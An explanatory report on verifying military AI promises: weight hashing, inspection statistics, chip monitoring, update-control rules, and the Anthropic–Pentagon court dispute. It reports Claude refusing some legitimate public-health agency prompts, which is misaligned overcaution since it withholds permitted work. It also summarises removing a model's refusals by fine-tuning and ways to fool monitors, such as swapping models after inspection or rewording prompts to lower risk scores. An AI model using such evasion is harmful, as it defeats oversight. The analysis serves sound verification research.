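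For weapons, Harack and colleagues suggest loading the model under joint supervision onto a device that encrypts it with a key unique to that device. Inspectors could later check the device's hash, perhaps even in wreckage, without being able to read the weights. They consider this the least speculative way to tie a tested model to a weapon, but they know of no hardware that can do this and guess that it would take several years to develop. A stricter version would permanently bind one model to one device, but few armies would accept it because nobody could update the software.

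Inspectors could also compare behaviour, which requires no special hardware. They would show the drone's camera a set of pictures and check the drone's answers against those of a sealed copy of classifier 4.2. If a substitute model gave a different answer from the original on one picture in 100, a test of 300 independent pictures would miss the substitution about 5 per cent of the time. However, the drone could pass the test by running the declared model in the hangar, then switch to the substitute in flight.

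### Why inspecting every declared drone may not be enough

Suppose inspectors have a reliable way to identify the software on a drone. The army declares 100 drones, all with classifier 4.2, but 10 of them carry something else. The inspectors choose 10 drones at random. The chance that the first has the declared software is 90/100. If it does, the chance for the next is 89/99, and so on. The chance that all ten have it is

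(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

The inspectors therefore have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one drone with other software. A larger sample improves the odds:

| Drones inspected out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 25 | 95% |

If the army can fool the check half the time, inspecting 10 drones gives only a 41 per cent chance.

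These figures hold only if the army has no drones beyond the declared 100. If it hides the ten and declares only 90, the inspectors can open every drone on the list and find nothing wrong.

To test whether the list is complete, outsiders need a sample that the army didn't choose. Wrecks can provide one, because drones from anywhere in the fleet can crash or be shot down. If the army leaves ten of its 100 drones off the list and an enemy recovers ten wrecks with legible serial numbers, there is again a 67 per cent chance that at least one number is not on the list. This assumes the army sends its undeclared drones into battle as often as the rest. An army that held them back for the first night of a major war would leave no such wrecks before then.

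A weights file has no serial number to distinguish it from a copy, and a single undeclared file can equip an entire fleet. Hashing can't reveal undeclared copies, because someone has to find a file before hashing it. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. The claim that no other copy exists covers every disk, memory card and laptop that nobody has examined.

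Governments can avoid part of this difficulty by making promises about weapons instead of files. Nobody can prove that an army has deleted every copy of an old classifier, but inspectors can count drones and check which model is installed on each. A stored copy does no harm until someone installs it. Installation may take only minutes, though, so the inspection results soon go out of date unless someone repeats the hash check.

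### Compressed copies and descendants

Most models that share an origin differ from one another. Engineers often compress a model to fit it onto a small computer, for example by storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. They also fine-tune models for new tasks and train new models on the answers of older ones, which is called distillation. A declaration or test of the original model applies to some of these derived models much more than to others.

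| Model | Does the declared hash match? | What a test of the original still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | The same function, if the sensor, settings and conditions are also the same |
| Compressed copy | No | Possibly much of it, but the army has to measure the difference |
| Fine-tuned descendant | No | Little that an outsider can rely on without new tests |
| Model trained on the original's answers | No | Nothing |

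The effect of compression is fairly easy to measure. If the compressed classifier wrongly flags a lorry, either the original wrongly flags it too or the two models disagree, so the compressed model's rate of wrong flags is at most the original's rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose tests support a rate below 1 in 1,000 for the original, and the two models disagree on 5 pictures in 1,000. The compressed model could then wrongly flag up to 6 in 1,000, six times the declared limit, even though it almost always gives the same answer as the original.

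An army could reduce that margin with little effort, because the comparison needs only the two models' answers and nobody has to know what the pictures show. If the models agreed on all of 30,000 independent pictures, the rule of three would support a disagreement rate below 1 in 10,000 for pictures of the same kind.

The same arithmetic applies to a fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, and it can do so in ways nobody intended. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and removed most of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. These experiments used chatbots rather than weapons, but an army that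 fine-tunes a planning model on its own manuals can't assume that the model will still refuse whatever it refused in the developer's tests.

Scher and Thiergart say that developers also often change a model after outside testers see it and before releasing it. They suggest a tamper-resistant record of changes, which could show that one model descends from another with only a few modifications. This would help an outsider reconstruct a model's history, but it would not show that the two models behave nearly the same, since ten examples were enough to change GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour drastically.

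Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, leaves even less to compare. Suppose a company promises that its model will not choose targets. An army could put a million questions to that model through an ordinary account and train its own model on the answers. The new weights would have no recognisable connection to the old file, and Harack and colleagues note that the training might use standard methods and ordinary amounts of computing. In theory, a state could prove where all its training data came from, but that would require tracking everything that every large model produces, which they call probably infeasible.

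A declaration can at least help outsiders track the changes that a government reports honestly. Harack and colleagues describe a model registry, a database that could record each model's hash, its maker, its test results and the computing used to develop it, including computing used for earlier models. The specimen drone declaration could have a similar entry listing the model that classifier 4.2 descends from, what the engineers changed and which tests they repeated. If the army listed a new training set but no new tests, outsiders would know that the old results might no longer apply. A government could still hide a descendant by leaving it out of the declaration.

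### Openly released models in armed forces

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others lose control of them. Lamberth and Scharre cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta tried to restrict but that someone leaked on the message board 4chan. They also note that open equivalents of two leading models, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals.

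Developers in both the United States and China have fine-tuned such models for military work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a tool for conversation and question answering on military subjects, by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research institute. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the terms once the weights were public.

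Days later Meta announced that US government agencies working on defence, and their contractors, could use Llama. Scale AI, the contractor whose staff helped to write the benchmark on nuclear decisions, introduced Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for military and intelligence work. Meta later extended the permission to some US allies. Other open models have no restriction on military use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not prohibit such use, although a government may still forbid its own forces to use the model.

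Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because the researchers described it in an academic paper, not through an inspection or a hash. The published evidence did not show whether the Chinese military had put the tool into service. If the researchers had not published, Meta would have had no download record that distinguished them from thousands of other users.

An open original model does give verifiers one advantage. If a state declares that its planning tool descends from a particular open model, a neutral laboratory can download that model and study it without asking permission. The laboratory might find, for example, that the original often recommends escalation when given a deadline, and then ask the state to show that fine-tuning removed the problem. An enemy can do the same research and keep the weaknesses it finds secret. Either way, the findings are only a guide to what to look for, because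 the fine-tuned version may behave differently.

### Counting chips instead of copies

Since nobody can count all copies of a file, some researchers want to monitor the machines that train and run models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, examines how states could oversee large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. A state would have to show that its declared computing follows the rules, that its known data centres do no other computing, and that it has no hidden data centres.

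Baker and colleagues list six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The three that depend on people could start soon. The three technical ones need substantial research, and until that is done a determined state could probably evade them.

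The power meters are an example of how such accounting could work. A data centre's owner declares every job. Inspectors repeat some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and use the meters to estimate the chips' total work. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that work, the remainder is too small for a secret training run.

In an example with invented numbers, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent, about 1.1 million remain unexplained. A training run on 5,000 chips for 60 days needs 7.2 million chip-hours, so it can't be hidden in the remainder. Fine-tuning a small drone classifier on eight chips for a day needs only 192 chip-hours, so it could be done more than 5,000 times within the unexplained 5 per cent.

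Inspectors could miss even the large run if its owner used data centres they didn't know about. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide a cluster of that size. Twenty such clusters might together carry out a training run that needs 100,000 chips, if training across distant sites keeps improving. They therefore propose tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and monitoring those plants is far easier than monitoring every building with a large electricity supply.

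Better training methods also reduce the number of chips inspectors have to look for. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors who kept the same threshold would miss more and more models as capable as those they had once monitored.

A small model on a weapon may never reach the threshold. Lamberth and Scharre explain that training a model takes far more computing than using it, so controlling chips is much less effective once the model exists. Scher and Thiergart note that a laptop can run small models. Baker and colleagues mostly exclude small-scale computing from their proposals, partly because monitoring it could intrude on consumer hardware, but they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Recognising missile launchers from a drone is one such use.

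Monitoring is more useful for large language models that help headquarters plan, because these usually run in data centres. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that could prove its memory has only ever held certain identified models. A defence ministry could use it to show that its declared chips had run only the planning model it had tested. Harack and colleagues also propose ways to monitor military chips without disclosing their locations. Such monitoring would still miss any chips the ministry had not declared.

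Scher and Thiergart offer a more speculative way to find every running copy. Each copy would have to send a small part of its calculation, such as one layer of the model, to a monitored data centre, and could not work without the reply. This might suit an office computer with a permanent connection. A drone built this way would stop recognising targets as soon as the enemy jammed its link, so an army at war would be tempted to install a complete copy.

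The human sources of evidence depend on how many people know, not on the number of chips. If 200 people work on a secret training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If three technicians load an undeclared classifier onto ten drones, the chance under the same assumption is 3 per cent.

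## Updated models: keeping an inspection result valid

Suppose inspectors find every drone in a fleet and confirm that each one runs classifier 4.2. Their finding is valid only until the army installs version 4.3. Lamberth and Scharre consider this a basic weakness of inspecting military AI. If a permitted weapon differs from a banned one only in its software, a state can change the software after the inspectors leave, much faster than it could build another missile or a uranium-enrichment plant. Lamberth and Scharre write that inspections will "remain a weak option" unless states can deal with such updates.

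The more often the software changes, the less an inspection shows about the version in use. An army that updates its drones every two weeks puts 26 versions into service in a year. Inspectors who come once a year examine one of them, so on a random day there is a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4 per cent, that the drones are running the inspected version. Four visits a year raise the chance to only 15 per cent. A common inspectorate would need 1,404 visits a year, instead of 54, to see every version of one type of drone in each of the 54 states that had endorsed the Political Declaration by early 2024.

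Surprise visits also work less well for drone software than for missiles. If reinstalling the declared software takes ten minutes per drone, five technicians can restore a fleet of 100 in 200 minutes. The 12 hours' notice that the Chemical Weapons Convention guarantees would give them plenty of time.

A ban on updates isn't realistic. Most updates are made for legitimate reasons, and an army that stopped making them would have to keep flying with known faults, perhaps including one in the stop command. Outsiders therefore need a way to find out quickly when an update affects the promise.

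### What an update can change

An update can change six things. The examples below concern the launcher-hunting drone, except the one on instructions, which concerns a language model that helps a headquarters plan.

| What changes | Example | Hash of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Engineers retrain the classifier on pictures of lorries that it wrongly flagged | Changes |
| Surrounding software | A new flight program keeps the drone circling when its link fails, instead of sending it home | Stays the same |
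| Instructions | Staff rewrite the standing text that the planning model reads before every question | Stays the same |
| Connected data | A technician loads a new map of towns | Stays the same |
| Permitted uses | A commander allows flights over suburbs | Stays the same |
| Learning in the field | The classifier adjusts its own weights after each flight | Changes, probably differently on each drone |

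A new map can change the drone's behaviour while the hash of the weights stays the same. The drone's government has declared that the drone strikes only targets at least 2 km from any town. Suppose the drone applies this limit by measuring the distance to the nearest town on its stored map. If the new map omits a town, by mistake or on purpose, the drone may attack a vehicle in that town's main street, even though the classifier is still version 4.2 and its hash matches the declaration.

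The hash can also stop matching even though the drone makes the same decision about every picture as before. This would happen if the weights file contained the names of the categories and an engineer corrected "luancher" to "launcher".

Separate hashes for the weights, the control software, the settings and the map would be more useful than a single hash of everything on the drone. A single hash would change when the town went missing, but it would also change with every new map and spelling correction, so outsiders would soon ignore it. With separate hashes, an outsider could see that only the map had changed and ask for the new list of towns. Hashing doesn't work for data that change by the minute, such as the positions of friendly troops. For those, a state could declare where the data come from and what the drone may do with them.

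A change in permitted use may leave no trace in the machine. If a commander signs an order that sends the drone over suburbs, every hash still matches. Outsiders can learn of the change only from the order or from where the strikes happen.

### Watching the software between visits

Mittelsteadt, and Lamberth and Scharre, suggest several ways to keep checking a weapon after the inspectors leave. Some rely on mature technology, but using them to verify promises about weapons is still a proposal.

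The simplest way to check whether a drone's software has changed since an inspection is to attach a small device that hashes the software from time to time and sends the result to an observer. The device would detect any change to the files it can read, provided that it calculates the hash itself instead of relying on the drone's computer.

The device's chance of catching forbidden software depends on how often it checks. Suppose it checks at unpredictable moments, once a day on average, and the army loads forbidden software onto a drone for a six-hour mission. The chance that no check falls within those six hours is e^(−6/24), or 78 per cent. If ten drones fly the mission and their devices check independently, the chance that all ten go undetected is 8 per cent. With checks once an hour on average, a single drone would go undetected about one time in 400.

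Frequent messages can expose the fleet's movements, as daily checkpoint reports can. The device could store its results until the drone lands, but outsiders would then learn of a breach only after the mission. Hashing is well established, but Mittelsteadt describes the device as theoretical.

Another approach is to protect the software against tampering. The US Department of Defense wants such methods to make altering a program so slow that a new generation has replaced it by the time anyone succeeds. One method, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that people can't read it but it still works as before. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with what they find on the next visit. They could also run the copy to test it, which they couldn't do with a hash, but a rival could do the same to look for weaknesses.

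Obfuscation was immature in 2021, when Mittelsteadt cited an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the best available techniques took about a day to crack. That falls far short of the Pentagon's aim, even for software that the army replaces every two weeks. A more basic problem is that these methods mainly make it hard for outsiders to alter a program, but here the possible cheat is the owner, who has the original code and can install something else. Someone still has to compare the installed program with the recorded one.

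A sensor could also monitor the computer without reading its software. Electronic devices give off faint electromagnetic emissions, known as Van Eck radiation, when they process code. Mittelsteadt proposes a sensor that learns a drone's normal emission patterns during an inspection and raises an alarm when it detects an unfamiliar one. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. The approach is attractive because the host reveals almost nothing about its code.

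But that figure doesn't account for false alarms. If each drone's sensor gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, a fleet of 100 will produce about one a day. Emissions also change as circuits age, and nearby power lines and radar jammers can disturb them. A drone at the front may be surrounded by jammers. The sensor may also be poor at detecting retraining. A retrained classifier with the same structure performs the same operations in the same order, only with different numbers, so its emissions could look much the same. The method seems better suited to detecting an extra program than a changed model.

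Engineers can prevent changes, rather than detect them, by fixing a function in hardware. Lamberth and Scharre mention read-only memory, which a computer can read but not rewrite, and chips built for a single purpose. With either one, the army can't correct a mistake without replacing a part in every drone. This would be a serious handicap for a classifier, which needs retraining whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. Fixed hardware is more practical for a verification checkpoint that accepts an order to fire only from the pilot's button, because a program that short should rarely need to change. Read-only memory is old and well understood, but inspectors would have to seal the part so that nobody could swap it.

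In the fifth method, the machine produces a signed report of what it runs, like the signed hashes that chips in data centres could produce. A related feature, secure boot, stops a chip from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common because they improve cybersecurity. They think such features could eventually verify claims about data centres with the smallest margin of error.

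For now, the two sides would have to trust whoever made the chip, since a supplier could have built in a secret way around the report. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to check that a chip's physical layout matches its published design. Owners might also have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Drones add further difficulties, because an enemy may capture one and try to extract the key, and a second, undeclared chip could do the work while the first one reports accurately.

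An army could combine these methods by fixing the checkpoint in hardware and hashing the settings that should rarely change. The classifier and the maps will keep changing no matter what the army does, so it needs a rule for when an old test of them is still valid.

### When a change needs a new test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar problem. It authorises one version of a device that contains AI, and the manufacturer soon wants to sell a better one. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes together with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, their impact, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes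 without applying again each time.

The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance illustrates the limits with invented examples. In one, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its detection rate stays within an agreed margin of the original version's. A retrained model that passes the planned test can go into use at once. If the retrained model can also predict instability, the manufacturer must apply again before claiming that it can, because the plan includes no test of predictions.

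In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change that its plan lists but judges the result against a different reference standard from the planned one, so it also has to apply again. A manufacturer can therefore avoid a new application only if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer tests it as the plan says.

No government appears to use such a rule to keep declarations about weapons valid. A rule for the launcher-hunting drone might look like this:

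- Proceed under the old declaration: the plan lists the change, the new version passes the planned test, and every entry in the declaration stays true apart from the version number and hash. The army records the new hash and the test results for inspectors.
- Give notice within a week: the army replaces a part, such as the camera or the map, with one that meets the specification in the plan, or it narrows the permitted use. It reports the new hashes, what it changed and which tests it repeated.
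- Test again before use: the change affects who approves an attack, how the drone responds to a stop command or a lost link, what it may attack, or where and when it may fly. The same applies to any change that the plan doesn't cover or that fails the planned test.

The rule has to compare each new version with the one that outsiders saw tested, as the plan for the patient monitor does. If it instead allowed each update to wrongly flag one more civilian vehicle in 10,000 than the version before, the rate could grow from 10 in 10,000 to 35 in 10,000 after 25 updates without any update breaking the rule.

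Testing would also be expensive. If each retrained version must be tested on 3,000 pictures that its developers have never seen, an army that retrains 25 times a year would need 75,000 pictures. It might retrain less often as a result, which would also make its declarations easier to follow.

The comparison with medicine has limits. The FDA reads the whole plan and can act against a manufacturer that departs from it, for example by seeking to have the product seized. Nobody has such powers over an army that made a voluntary promise. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. A defence ministry could publish a similar outline, but an enemy could learn from a full list of planned changes which weaknesses the army was trying to fix. The ministry could give the details to a neutral body instead.

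An army also can't plan as far ahead as a manufacturer of hospital equipment, because its enemy keeps looking for new ways to defeat the drone. Revising the rule through diplomacy might take too long. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that AI may advance considerably during negotiations. A small technical panel could revise the list of permitted changes faster, if governments were willing to give it that authority.

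### Three updates to one drone

Suppose the drone's engineers retrain the classifier because it keeps mistaking milk lorries for launchers. The plan lists this kind of retraining, and the retrained classifier, version 4.3, passes the planned test on new pictures. The army can install it under the old declaration, even though all the weights may have changed. If version 4.3 turns out to recognise radar trucks as well, the army can't use that ability until it has tested and declared it, just as the manufacturer of the patient monitor can't advertise predictions.

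Next, the camera's supplier goes out of business and the army fits a different camera. The classifier's weights stay the same, but its input images change slightly. The FDA gives a similar hypothetical example, a program that analyses skin lesions. The manufacturer can extend it to two more smartphones because their cameras meet the minimum specification in its plan, but a thermal camera would require a new application. Under the drone rule, another daylight camera that meets the specification requires notice and a repeat of the planned test. A thermal camera requires a full new test because it would let the drone operate at night, outside its permitted use.

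In the third update, a technician changes one word in the settings file, so that a drone that loses its link continues its attack instead of returning home. This is the smallest of the three changes but by far the most serious. Even if a new test showed that the setting works reliably, it would violate the government's declaration that an operator approves every target. The government would have to publicly withdraw that entry before using the new setting. An outsider who judged updates by how much code they changed would worry about the retrained classifier and overlook this one.

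### Updates on the eve of a war

Better monitoring could make a crisis more dangerous. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an army might update its software just before a conflict to make it work better, and that the resulting alert could lead other states to assume the army had broken an agreement.

Suppose two states have massed troops on their border, and the monitoring devices on 40 of one state's drones report new software. That state's army changed the radio program after discovering that the other state could jam the drones' control link. The other state knows only that 40 software hashes have changed. It may fear that the drones no longer need human approval, and decide to attack before they take off.

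Such alerts would probably be most common when they were most dangerous, because armies have a strong reason to fix faults just before they fight. They would also be weak evidence of a breach. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a breach at 10 per cent before the alert, and that a state intending a breach would certainly change its software that night, but so would 80 per cent of states with no such intention. The alert should then raise the rival's estimate only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 12 per cent. That increase should hardly change an analyst's judgement, but people reading the alert under pressure may overreact to it.

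One remedy is to have the devices report only on the parts that matter for the promise. Suppose an honest state would change the checkpoint or the lost-link setting on such a night only one time in 20. An alert about those parts would raise the rival's estimate of the chance of a breach from 10 to 69 per cent. If these estimates are right, about three in ten such alerts would still occur without a breach. The rival would also receive fewer alerts, because a change to the army's radio program alone would not trigger one.

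The army could also prepare a wartime version, have a neutral team test it in advance and declare the version's hash. The rival would then recognise that version if the army installed it during a crisis. But the version might not protect against jamming that the enemy had introduced since the test, and the rival could treat its installation as a sign of an imminent attack.

The army could also send an explanation with the alert, for example through a channel like the one the United States and China announced in 2026. It might say that it had changed the radio program on 40 drones and left the checkpoint alone. The rival could use the checkpoint's hash to confirm that the checkpoint hadn't changed, if each device reported that hash separately. This seems to be the most useful reply, because the rival wouldn't have to rely only on the army's word. The two sides would need to agree beforehand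 which parts to hash.

If the rival still isn't satisfied, it could ask the army to go back to the last inspected version. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider in advance when they would reverse an update. A hospital may be able to do without an improvement for a week, but an army would probably refuse, because going back would restore a fault that its enemy knows how to exploit.

None of these measures works if the devices stop reporting. Jamming near the front may block honest reports, so missing reports can't count as proof of a breach. But a state could then cheat by jamming its own devices. States could agree that after a certain number of hours without a report, the owner must let a neutral team read the stored results, but this would come too late if a war began the next morning.

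### Systems that learn in the field

All this assumes that someone issues an update, but a system that learns in the field changes its own weights. Areej, in Homeland Security News Wire, contrasts such systems with static ones, which learn from a fixed dataset before use. Most AI systems are static. A certificate shows that a system met certain requirements under stated conditions at a particular time, so it loses value as the system keeps learning. If 100 drones each learn from their own flights, there may be 100 untested versions by the end of the first day.

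An enemy can influence what an adaptive weapon learns. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort the data it receives. For example, a drone's classifier might learn from its operators' decisions. If an enemy hid a few launchers in milk lorries, the operators could end up approving attacks on those lorries, and the classifier might then start to flag milk lorries in general.

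Measure I of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* addresses this risk. Under it, states should ensure, "through processes such as monitoring", that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It covers "self-learning or continuously updating" systems, so it arguably applies to a drone that receives new software every two weeks as well as to one that learns by itself. But it doesn't specify which safety features are critical, how much they may degrade or how often a state should check. Each state does its own monitoring and doesn't have to report the results.

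A government could make this promise easier to check by listing the features, the version it compares them with, the schedule of checks and what it will do if a check fails. Some features can stay outside the part that learns. If the stop command, the ban on flying near towns and the checkpoint for release orders run on separate, fixed software, the classifier can't alter them, and an ordinary hash check still works on that software.

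The ability to tell a lorry from a launcher can't be separated in this way, because the classifier keeps relearning it, so it needs regular testing on a fixed set of pictures. Suppose each drone classifies 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles every night. A drone that still wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 should make about three mistakes, while one whose rate has risen to 5 in 1,000 through learning should make about 15. A rule that grounds any drone with nine or more mistakes would catch the worse classifier on about 96 per cent of nights and ground a sound one less than once in 200 nights. With 100 drones, that still means a false alarm roughly every two or three nights.

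The classifier must not train on these pictures, and outsiders would need to choose some of them and replace them from time to time. Even then, the classifier that had learned to attack milk lorries would pass if none of the pictures showed one.

An army can avoid much of the difficulty by separating data collection from learning. The drones record what they see, engineers at a base retrain a single model on the recordings, and the new version goes through the same rule for changes as any other update. The army then has one model to test and one hash to declare for the whole fleet. The drones would adapt in days or weeks instead of hours, which could lead to deaths if the enemy changed its methods every day. Areej doesn't rule out learning in the field, but she wants clear limits on where and when adaptive systems may operate, and reliable ways to deactivate or reassess them when their behaviour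 changes.

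## Companies: checking suppliers, and suppliers checking their customers

The engineers who retrain a drone's classifier may work for a company rather than the army, which makes two more checks necessary. Outsiders need to check whether the company keeps its promises about military AI, such as testing each model before an army uses it. The company also needs to check whether its military customer respects agreed limits, such as a ban on attacks without human approval. Even a company that sincerely promises its model won't control autonomous weapons may have no way to find out whether it does.

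The best public evidence on how suppliers check their customers comes from a lawsuit. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, sued the Pentagon after a dispute over limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts about how the Pentagon gets, tests and runs Claude.

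### What a supplier can see

Anthropic has three layers of protection on its commercial version of Claude. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, where the company has much less control. One safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Once a model is in service, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down, so Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is only a contract term.

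The table compares ways of checking in four places where a model might run. The entries for the supplier's own servers and for closed networks are based largely on the court record. Checking on a government cloud depends on the contract, and the entries for weapons are inferences.

| Means | Supplier's own servers | Government cloud | Closed classified network | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | The supplier holds them | The supplier sees what the contract allows | The customer holds them | The customer holds them, if the weapon keeps any |
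| Cleared staff | Rarely necessary | Can work alongside users | Can see inside, but may not report outside | Seldom present |
| Technical limits | Trained refusals and live filters | Trained refusals, and filters if the customer accepts them | Trained refusals, and filters that the customer controls | Whatever the supplier built in, until the customer changes it |
| Audit clause | Adds little, since the supplier has the records | Could open the records to the supplier | Could admit a cleared auditor | Could cover mission records and recovered weapons |
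| Withdrawing service | Immediate | Needs the cloud operator's help | Affects only future versions | Affects only future versions |
| Who can overrule the supplier | The government, by law | The customer, through the cloud operator | The customer | The customer, down to the unit that loads the software |

Even a supplier that could read every prompt would learn only part of what it needs to know. A request to link the phone locations of a million Americans would stand out because the prompt shows whose phones are involved and how many. But after a request to rank 30 vehicles in a drone's video by military value, an officer might study the ranking for an hour before deciding, or a missile might hit the first vehicle on the list within seconds. The prompt would be the same in both cases, so the supplier would also need to know what happens to the answer.

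The customer could withhold its prompts and share only summary data, such as a monthly count of high risk scores in each category. If one count rose from 2 to 400, the supplier would have a reason to ask why. The customer would still reveal roughly how much sensitive work it does with the model, and users who knew what raised the score could reword their prompts to keep it low.

A supplier's staff can see more of how a military customer uses its AI if they have security clearances. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting. But the customer that grants a clearance can also withdraw it, and an engineer who sees a forbidden use on a classified network can't describe it to uncleared colleagues or the public.

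Refusals that come from training are part of the model's weights, so they still work where the supplier can't see how the model is used. But they can also block legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A customer that can fine-tune the model may also be able to remove the refusals, as researchers did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

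A supplier can close an account on its own servers in minutes. But a model on a customer's closed network keeps running after the supplier withdraws, and the supplier can only decline to provide the next one. Updating Claude, unlike updating ordinary software, requires Anthropic to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using. Withdrawal therefore hurts the customer only gradually, as the old model falls behind competing models.

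### The dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

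Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. As the court observed, Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger in the first case and as essential to national security in the second.

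Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei, sent new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

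Michael had also written the four-page memo that contained the Pentagon's whole case for the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. In court, the Pentagon produced no evidence that Anthropic could do this and stopped relying on the argument. The evidence that Anthropic lacks the access to do so came from its own executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon controls its own networks and had a strong reason to contradict them if they were wrong.

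This evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it also shows how weak the company's two limits are in practice. Anthropic can't access the network to disable Claude, so it also can't see how anyone uses it there. The Pentagon could have broken both limits without Anthropic knowing.

Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. In a later declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, his complaint seems fair, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. The arrangement would also have been a poor check, since Anthropic would have learned of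 a forbidden use only if the Pentagon asked permission first.

Michael also cited as evidence of a "hostile posture" that an Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. Other suppliers may now hesitate even to ask how the military uses their models.

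### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and the judge found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

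The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike.

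The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

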